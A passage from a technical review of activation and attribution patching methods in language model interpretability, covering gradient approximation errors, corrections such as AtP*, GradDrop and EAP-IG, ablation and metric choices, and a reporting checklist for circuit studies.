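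Attention weights can produce very large errors. If a patch changes only one key, the head's weight on that token is a sigmoid function of a score s, which compares the token's match with those of all the other tokens:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad \text{slope} = \sigma(s)\,(1 - \sigma(s))$$

If a patch moves s from 6 to −2, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. The table compares this fall with three gradient-based estimates.

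| Method | Fall in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.878 |
| Slope at s = 6 | 0.020 |
| Slope at s = −2 | 0.840 |
| Average slope at 5.2, 3.6, 2.0, 0.4 and −1.2 | 0.887 |

At s = 6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts less than a fortieth of the true change. The slope at s = −2 happens to give a good estimate. A researcher who takes gradients in one run could therefore miss a key that gradients from the other run would reveal, even though the exact change in the weight is the same size in both directions. Averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps solves the problem in this case but requires five gradients instead of one.

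Attribution patching can also overestimate an effect. If s rises from 0 to 8, the weight rises by 0.50, but the slope at 0 gives an estimate of 2, which is impossible because an attention weight cannot exceed 1. Nanda considers overestimates less serious than underestimates. An exact patch will reveal an overestimate, but a researcher may never check a component whose estimated effect is close to zero.

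Syed and colleagues found an overestimate of this kind in the circuit that completes Python documentation. They moved one edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the metric as they did. The curve flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the final change.

Across all the edges in that model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took this as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by a factor of two, but wide scatter also lowers a fitted slope. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the exact effects have almost the same spread. Halving every estimate would therefore not correct the errors.

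### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component, and in a second set of experiments they did the same with each neuron. In one test, the task was to name a city's country, and the city was Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted prompt.

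In Pythia-12B, attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low. Many of them were ones whose patches changed an attention weight considerably, as the sigmoid example would predict. Kramár and colleagues corrected this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\text{patched weights} - \text{original weights}) \cdot \nabla M(\text{original weights})$$

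In the example, this query-key correction would use the true fall of 0.878. The estimate could still be wrong if later layers respond nonlinearly to the head's output. Correcting all the queries and keys in the model takes less computation than two forward passes, because the researcher can combine saved keys and queries without rerunning anything else. The correction accounted for most of the improvement in the attention rankings on the Barcelona prompt.

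The metric can saturate too. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a patch lowers the log-odds of the correct one from 6 to −2. The log probability falls by 2.12, but extrapolating from its slope at the starting point gives a fall of only 0.02. The logit difference falls by 8 and doesn't saturate at this step, because it is linear in the logits. Kramár and colleagues mostly used log probability. When they compared three metrics on IOI prompts in Pythia-12B, the choice of metric seemed to make little difference to how well their improved method ranked the components.

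### Effects that cancel

A component's direct and indirect effects can almost cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is. Later layers often counteract earlier ones, so this error could affect many components.

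Kramár and colleagues' remedy is called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output. It then combines the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\text{GradDrop estimate} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|\text{estimate with layer } l \text{ blocked}\right|$$

If the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined estimate is (1.0 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. The component no longer appears negligible, although the exact match with the true total is a coincidence.

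In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the rankings of the neurons that ordinary attribution patching had underrated most. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of these neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

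The extra backward passes are worthwhile mainly for a single pair of prompts. The cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so it matters less when researchers average absolute estimates over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend the query-key correction for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons when computing such averages. They recommend AtP\*, which combines the query-key correction with GradDrop, for single pairs.

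### Large changes and layer normalisation

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for attention heads and for most whole attention and MLP layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

The effect of patching a whole residual-stream state is hard to approximate partly because the state contains many pieces of information that later layers combine. Suppose a later component multiplies two features, A and B, which are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Patching the residual stream changes both at once, so the product rises from 0 to 1. But the gradient of the product with respect to each feature is the other feature's value, which is 0 in the corrupted run, so attribution patching estimates no change. If each feature came from a different component, patching either component alone would have no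 effect, and the estimate would be right.

Attribution patching may fail on the first MLP layer for another reason. Nanda thinks this layer acts largely as an extended embedding of the current token in GPT-2 small. With about 50,000 possible tokens, there is little reason to expect the model to respond smoothly to values halfway between two of them, so the slope at one token may not predict the effect of switching to another.

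Layer normalisation causes a further error. In simplified form, it divides the residual stream by its length, so only the direction matters. Suppose a patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both vectors have length 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged and the correct result is (0, 1). But the gradient along the stream's current direction is zero, because moving in that direction changes only the length. Attribution patching therefore estimates (1, 1), which adds the new signal without removing the old one.

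Nanda expected residual-stream estimates near the last layer to be almost perfect, since little computation remains, but normalisation made them unreliable. He suggests treating the length as a constant when calculating gradients as a possible solution. In the example, this gives the correct result, (0, 1). But if the patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the true normalised result is still (1, 0). The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, while the constant-length version predicts (2, 0).

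Kramár and colleagues worked out that, in this simplified setting, fixing the length reduces the error with rare exceptions when the old and new vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often increases it at smaller angles. Fixing the length should therefore help with patches to the whole residual stream, but not with patches to individual heads and neurons, which change the stream only slightly. They did not test this on a real model.

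Relevance patching, the method in *RelP* (2025), replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing a score backwards through a network. On 100 IOI prompts, its estimates correlated better with exact effects than attribution patching's did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where ordinary gradients are least reliable. The comparison covered eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

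The correlation does not measure whether the estimates are the right size. It would still be perfect if every estimate were twice the exact effect. The comparison also used only the IOI task, so it doesn't show how well relevance patching works on tasks such as factual recall, where other gradient methods have had large errors.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

With KL divergence from the clean run's output as the metric, attribution patching fails completely for noising. Noising takes the gradient at the clean run, where the divergence is zero. Because the divergence can't be negative, this is its minimum, so every gradient and every estimate is zero, whatever the components do. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using each task's own metric, such as logit difference. Denoising doesn't have this problem because it takes the gradient at the corrupted run, where the divergence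 is usually above zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead take gradients at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the prompts' token embeddings and runs the model on each blend. Its score for the edge from component u to component v is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

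Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, e and e′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and L is a loss that increases as performance falls. The gradient is taken with respect to v's input. With m = 5, the setting they chose, the blends range from one-fifth clean to fully clean. The method still scores all edges together, so five steps take about five times as many passes as EAP, regardless of how many edges the model has.

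Blending the whole prompt solves the zero-gradient problem, but it also changes all the other activations. EAP-IG therefore may not converge to the exact effect of patching one edge as the number of steps increases. The earlier example in which later layers square the residual stream shows the difference. On the clean prompt, the component adds 1 and its bypass adds 2. On the corrupted prompt, both add 0.

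| Method | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 5 | 1 |
| One gradient | 6 | 0 |
| Average gradient over blended prompts | 3 | 3 |

Averaging over blended prompts gives the mean of the two exact effects. This avoids a score of zero but hides how much the component's effect depends on the direction. Averaging while changing only the component's own activation would converge on 5 and 1 but need separate passes for each component.

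Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, comparing years, and naming a capital's country. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that recovered at least 85% of its performance. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP on every task, and more faithful on many. Circuits from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both, so approximation errors still reduced faithfulness on some tasks.

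These results also show that overlap with a known circuit is a weak test of an approximation, because a method can find most of the expected edges without measuring their effects accurately. Both gradient methods recovered most of the components in reference circuits, yet their circuits differed in faithfulness. Syed and colleagues had used such overlap to compare EAP with ACDC, which uses exact patches. EAP recovered the published circuits better on two of three tasks, even though its estimates on the documentation task agreed poorly with exact patching.

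### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang try to calculate the missing curvature directly. Their correction adds the second-order term to the usual estimate:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \delta \cdot \nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The full Hessian matrix H would be far too large to compute, but the formula uses only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which a second backward pass gives. For large changes, the method splits δ into K equal steps and applies the correction at each one, which should make the remaining error shrink roughly as 1/K².

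In the sigmoid example, a single correction at s = 6 raises the predicted fall from 0.020 to only 0.098. The curve is so flat there that even its second derivative gives little sign of the steep section ahead. Five corrected steps predict 0.920, much closer to the true 0.878.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table shows some of the results, with averaged gradients taken along the path of each head's own activation.

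| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |
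| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

On IOI, five steps removed more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, the patches were too large for a single correction, so it doubled the error.

The correction made much less difference to factual recall. The original errors may have been so large partly because Zhang and Wang replaced the token at a fixed position with a random vocabulary token instead of using a matched subject. But that does not explain why the improved estimates stayed so far from the exact effects. In Gemma-2-2B, five corrected steps and ten averaged gradients had almost the same error, about 41%. Both methods should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps increases. That they agree with each other but not with exact patching suggests that curvature is not the only source of the remaining error.

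A lower approximation error does not always mean a better circuit. GIM, a gradient method designed to find faithful circuits, estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

Zhang and Wang also argue that earlier corrections are inadequate because they address only the nonlinearity at the patched component, while most of the curvature comes from later layers. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). This is good evidence against corrections based on local curvature, but weaker evidence against AtP\*, which recalculates attention weights exactly and changes how gradients pass through later layers. Their comparison omitted both AtP\* and relevance patching.

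To decide which components need correction, they divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means the curvature could change the result substantially. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct.

In GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged components reportedly achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. However, the ratio already contains the correction term, so calculating it for every component should take about as much computation as correcting every component. The reported saving appears to omit the computation needed for the ratio.

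The correction also takes more compute than the exact patching it approximates. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt, and ten for five steps. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head and prompt. For a short list of doubtful components, exact patching therefore seems to take less compute than a corrected estimate, and it has no approximation error.

### When to confirm with exact patching

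Attribution patching is safest for choosing which of many small components to test. Kramár and colleagues use it to rank components by estimated effect, then patch them exactly, starting at the top. The exact patching removes false positives, so the main risk is that an important component ranks too low for anyone to check. In their tests, ranking by attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than searching at random or patching components in groups. It worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated text passages, so it doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts.

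They also developed a way to estimate how large an effect the ranking could have missed. After setting aside the top components, the researcher patches many random subsets of the rest, each containing perhaps 1% or 3% of them. If one of the remaining components had a large effect, the subsets that include it would give different results on average from those that don't. A statistical test uses these differences to set an upper bound on the effect of any missed component at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up when components are patched together, so strong interactions could make it misleading.

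Attribution patching can rank effects well and still misestimate their sizes. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the estimated and exact rankings had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.72, but the estimates of the largest effects were off by about half the range. Kramár and colleagues did not examine effect sizes, because they expected researchers to measure them with exact patches. Reported effect sizes should therefore come from exact patches.

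Exact patches also matter for components near the cut-off for a circuit. In Zhang and Wang's test on IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. It missed head 4.11, a Previous Token head that ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, with an estimated effect less than a quarter of its true size. Running exact patches on the heads with the 30 largest estimates, instead of only the top 20, would have found it.

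Attribution patching estimates are least accurate for whole layers and the residual stream, where there are usually few enough components to patch exactly. Denoising also needs more caution than noising. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* ranked components noticeably less accurately on the IOI task with denoising than with noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

For circuits, Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on those that remain. On the documentation task, this combination recovered the published circuit better than EAP alone. Zhang and Wang also mention Guided-AP, which uses a few exact patches to learn the systematic errors in the estimates, then corrects the estimates for unpatched components.

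Even a perfect approximation would miss the same components as the experiment it approximates because of the choice of prompts, direction or metric. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice on interpreting patches and choosing a metric therefore applies equally to gradient-based estimates. These estimates also depend on the replacement value. An estimate based on a corrupted prompt does not predict the effect of zero ablation, which requires a separate estimate with −a as the change in the activation.

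## Recommended practice and reporting

Researchers who give advice on patching agree on several things to avoid, such as using probability as the only metric. They disagree on which corrupted prompts to use and whether the field should have a standard ablation method.

### What researchers recommend

Zhang and Nanda recommend symmetric token replacement when suitable tokens exist and noise otherwise, because replacement keeps the model's internal states close to those of ordinary prompts. They recommend logit difference as the metric because it cancels out the effect of components that raise every name's score and still detects negative components, but they also consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. They advise patching single layers first, and restoring several layers together only if single layers seem to have small effects. If a prompt has several key tokens, they suggest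 corrupting different ones in turn. Their experiments covered only denoising, so the evidence for this advice is weaker for noising.

Heimersheim and Nanda base their advice on experience with the method. They usually prefer patching between two prompts to zero or mean ablation, because the researcher can choose which property to change and keep the others fixed. They recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring and wide ones for confirming a circuit. They also suggest starting with large units, such as the residual stream at each layer, then moving to smaller ones, and finally using path patching to see which components communicate directly.

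Path patching can distinguish two mechanisms that look identical under ordinary patching. Suppose heads A and B both affect the output, and B reads A's output. Head A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B strengthens or weakens A's signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

Miller and colleagues want the test to match the claim, and do not recommend a particular ablation. For example, a researcher who describes a circuit as edges at certain token positions should ablate edges at those positions. They also ask researchers to describe the procedure precisely, consider exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform, and evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

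Vaidvanathan and colleagues advise measuring interaction effects instead of trying to remove them. They give the example of a medical study of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol made infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older people. Averaging over both groups would have hidden the pattern. In a model, a large interaction indicates that a head's effect depends on the prompt, and that ranking heads one at a time may miss part of the mechanism.

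*From Approximation to Emergence* includes two further checks: testing on prompt families not used in the discovery, and patching unrelated states as a control. If patching an unrelated state restores the behaviour just as well, the effect isn't specific to the component under study.

### Where the advice conflicts

Zhang and Nanda want the corrupted prompt to be a valid example of the task, which an ABC prompt is not. With symmetric replacement, the whole mechanism runs normally on both prompts and only its answer changes. Noising and denoising then rank the heads almost identically, so the choice between them matters much less.

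Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider that agreement a weakness because they expect symmetric replacement to hide the heads that detect repetition. Someone who used only symmetric replacement could conclude that GPT-2 selects between the names without first detecting that one of them occurs twice.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Zhang and Nanda argue mainly against noise, and ABC prompts contain none. The remaining choice is what to hold constant, which depends on the question. A circuit claimed to be complete should pass tests with both kinds of corrupted prompt.

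Researchers also disagree about whether to use one standard ablation method for every question. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation as a canonical measure of importance. A shared standard would make scores comparable across papers and stop researchers from trying several ablations and publishing the most flattering result. Miller and colleagues reply, in effect, that the ablation partly defines the task, so no standard can be right for every question.

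A benchmark exists to compare algorithms, so a fixed ablation is sensible there. For a claim about how a model works, the researcher should choose the ablation that fits the claim. Choosing it before seeing the results, and also reporting the score under the benchmark's ablation, would remove most of the opportunity to pick a flattering score.

The disagreement over metrics is milder, and Nanda co-authored papers on both sides. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics, because they all come from the same run and take almost no extra compute. They also suggest internal metrics, such as how much a Name Mover head attends to the indirect object. When the metrics conflict, they trust logit difference most.

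Using many metrics increases the risk of false positives. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads followed a normal distribution, six or seven heads would be more than two standard deviations from the mean regardless of what they did. Reporting every head flagged by any of five metrics would make the list even longer. Researchers can avoid this by naming one main metric in advance and using the others to check its results.

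Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of metric to matter less when confirming a circuit, because all metrics should then agree. Tests of the IOI circuit suggest caution, because even changing the order of averaging substantially raised its faithfulness score.

### A reporting checklist

The six choices that Miller and colleagues list describe the intervention. A reader also needs to know the claim, the prompts, the metric, and how much the results vary. The table includes all of these for a hypothetical experiment on head 9.9, a Name Mover, with invented results.

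| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour, the component, and what would count against the claim | On IOI prompts, head 9.9 adds the indirect object's name to the output. A denoising effect near zero would count against this. |
| Prompts | Their source and number, and which ones guided the choice of component | 1,000 prompts from five templates, half in each name order. Ten other templates guided the choice of head. |
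| Corruption | Which tokens change and what stays the same | Three new names replace the originals (ABC). The template stays the same. |
| Component and positions | Size of the unit, node or edge, and token positions | The head's whole output (a node) at the last token. Later layers recompute. |
| Replacement value and reference data | What goes in and where it comes from | The head's activation on the matched prompt |
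| Direction | Which run receives which activations | Both: clean into corrupted, and corrupted into clean |
| Metric and averaging | The formula, any scaling, and the order of averaging | Logit of the indirect object minus logit of the subject, unscaled, averaged over prompts |
| Results and spread | Average, variation between prompts, and poor cases | Denoising: 2.4, standard deviation 1.2. Noising: 0.3, standard deviation 0.9, with no benefit from the head on 37% of prompts. |
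| Control | The same patch where the claim predicts little effect | Ten heads outside the published circuit: largest average effect 0.1 in either direction |
| Second method | At least one other defensible choice, with its result | Mean ablation over 1,000 ABC prompts, with a separate mean for each template: 0.4. Symmetric replacement: 2.1 for denoising, 1.6 for noising. |

Reporting only denoising would make head 9.9 look essential, and reporting only noising with ABC prompts would make it look minor. Reporting both lets the reader calculate the interaction, 0.3 − 2.4 = −2.1. The head's clean output is enough to restore much of the preference for the right name, but the intact model loses little of that preference without it.

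The researcher should also check where the gain of 2.4 in logit difference comes from. If the log probability of "Mary" rises by 2.3 and that of "John" falls by 0.1, the patch promotes the right name. If both fall, with "John" falling by 2.4 more than "Mary", the gain is the same, but the patch may only have damaged the model.

Standard deviations matter here because averages over many prompts can look misleadingly precise. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is only 0.04, but this treats the prompts as independent when they come from just five templates. Averages for each template, which might range from 1.9 to 2.8, would better show how far the result generalises.

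Papers should describe the patching direction in full because the names for these methods are ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing", which some researchers use for Meng and colleagues' noise method and others use for denoising in general.

Papers that use optimised constants should also report how they optimised them, because a search that stops too early makes a component look more important than it is. Mueller and colleagues give enough detail for another researcher to repeat their search. They start from the component's mean and train for up to 1,000 steps, with batches of 20 examples and an initial learning rate of 0.001. They check the loss on separate validation data every 50 steps and stop if it has not improved for 150 steps.

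### When two methods disagree

Before comparing two methods, researchers should repeat one of them on a new sample of prompts. If the ranking of heads changes as much between samples as between methods, sampling variation is enough to explain the disagreement. Effect sizes are more useful than lists of "detected" heads, which are especially unstable because a tiny change in effect can move a head across the cut-off.

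A larger disagreement may mean that the methods measure different things. If so, the researcher should be able to predict the disagreement from what each method holds constant, then confirm the prediction with another experiment. If the disagreement is an artefact, it depends on something irrelevant to the claim, such as the noise sample or a probability that was already close to zero. The table gives tests for some common cases.

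| Disagreement | Sign of a different question | Sign of an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation | An average over general text does as much damage as zeros, so the component supplies something these prompts need | An average over general text does little damage, so zeros mainly remove an offset the model always expects |
| A head matters with ABC prompts but not with symmetric replacement | Its activation changes only when the repetition disappears | The result changes with a new sample of names |
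| Noise shows an effect that token replacement doesn't | The effect appears when the replacement is a different type of subject | The effect changes greatly with the noise level or sample |
| Logit difference and probability disagree | The component raises or lowers both answers together | The probability was near 0 or 1 before the patch |
| A gradient estimate and an exact patch disagree | None, because both aim to measure the same effect | The exact patch settles the matter |

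These signs are inconclusive evidence. In the first row, for example, an average over general text might also be unnatural for the prompts under study.

Noising and denoising are designed to test different things, so a gap between their results isn't an error, but it does need an explanation. The sign of the interaction isn't enough to explain it. For example, the Induction heads and the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small both have positive interactions, even though they have opposite effects on the score.

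Vaidvanathan and colleagues learned more about Negative Name Mover 10.7 by ablating other heads as well. In the intact model, head 10.7 has a noising effect of −1.25, so the model favours the right name more strongly without it. The effect shrank to −0.62 when they ablated S-Inhibition head 8.6. When they ablated the three Name Movers instead, it became +0.27, so the head now helped. "Negative" therefore describes what head 10.7 does while the Name Movers are working. A researcher who tested it only with the Name Movers ablated would have reported the opposite role without making an experimental mistake.

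Such conflicts between research groups can go unresolved for years. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2025 paper found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods had made the results impossible to compare.

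### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies test more than one method. Li and Subramani repeated their main zero-ablation tests with mean ablation. They measured all accuracies on examples they had not used to find the circuits, and compared each circuit with a random set that had the same number of components of each type. They matched the types because ablating an MLP layer and ablating an attention head can do very different amounts of damage. They also used two attribution methods, whose component scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

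In 2026, Kulumba and colleagues compared noise with word replacement, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared three ablations of the IOI circuit. But two other 2026 studies of factual recall used only noise, three years after Zhang and Nanda recommended against it where token replacement was possible. According to the background section of *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave their choices of replacement value, metric and reference distribution implicit.

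These examples cannot show what is typical, and no known audit counts how many papers report such choices or test a second method. The closest is Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, who examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

- The circuit includes every path that contributes to the behaviour.
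- The patch doesn't activate a dormant path.
- The metric reflects the property in question.

None of the ten papers Lin and Liu searched had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers to cover several methods and venues, and only one person coded them, so the counts are not an estimate of how common the problem is.

They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger sample had such a section. This adds little, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text where a section would appear. The coders also agreed only weakly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither sample includes data on ablation methods, baselines or metrics.

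Lin and Liu want the major machine learning conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each main assumption, show how sensitive the conclusions are to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

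Lan and colleagues instead propose an online platform where researchers would post replications and negative results and gradually turn them into guidelines. Their guideline for activation patching is to use several prompt distributions and track how the outcomes vary. They write that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to auditing. They base their proposal partly on MIAME, a 2001 standard for the minimum information biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

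Both proposals face the objection that researchers will fill in checklists without thinking. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. Lan and colleagues also respond to the complaint that standards restrict creative work, arguing that guidelines should cover only the minimum and stay open to revision. That complaint has more force against requiring everyone to use mean ablation than against requiring them to report which ablation they used.

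Software has made it easier to run a second method. Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library supports zero, mean and resample ablation. *MURANO* (2026) presents a tool for combining patching, path patching and other methods in one reproducible experiment. The availability of these options does not show how often researchers use them.

Software defaults can also affect results. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, shifts the logits by default so that their mean is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this makes the raw logit of an answer less sensitive to components that raise every logit. Two researchers who measure the raw logit could therefore get different scores for the same patch if only one of them centres the logits. Papers should name the software used and describe any processing of the weights or logits.

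Benchmarks such as MIB have come closest to setting common rules, but a researcher cannot tell from a high score whether the circuit would also score well under a different ablation.

### The cost of checking large models

Reporting the choices takes almost no effort at any scale, but repeating the experiment under other choices can take a lot of computation because the number of runs multiplies. A modest check might use two corruptions and both patching directions, for four settings. With 100 prompt pairs, testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 × 4 × 100 = 57,600 patched runs. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so the same check takes 480,000 runs. Each run also needs about 12 times as much computation because the model has about 12 times as many parameters, so the whole check needs roughly 100 times as much.

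Interactions between components are even harder to test. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and GPT-2 XL has 719,400. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to control for all interactions, and that this is infeasible for the large models researchers now want to study. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that exhaustive testing requires too much computation on the most advanced models.

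Researchers can save compute by concentrating the checks on the components that the paper makes claims about. They can rank all the heads with gradients under each of the four settings, then run exact patches on those near the top of any list. If 20 heads in GPT-2 XL qualify, the four settings together take 8,000 patched runs instead of 480,000.

Using gradients to choose which heads to patch saves compute, but it can miss heads whose effects the gradients underestimate. Exact patches on a random sample of the remaining heads would give some idea of how often this happens, though a small sample could easily miss one important head among more than a thousand. This kind of check can support a claim that the listed heads matter, but claiming that no other head matters requires much more testing, and on a large model the researcher may have to omit that claim.
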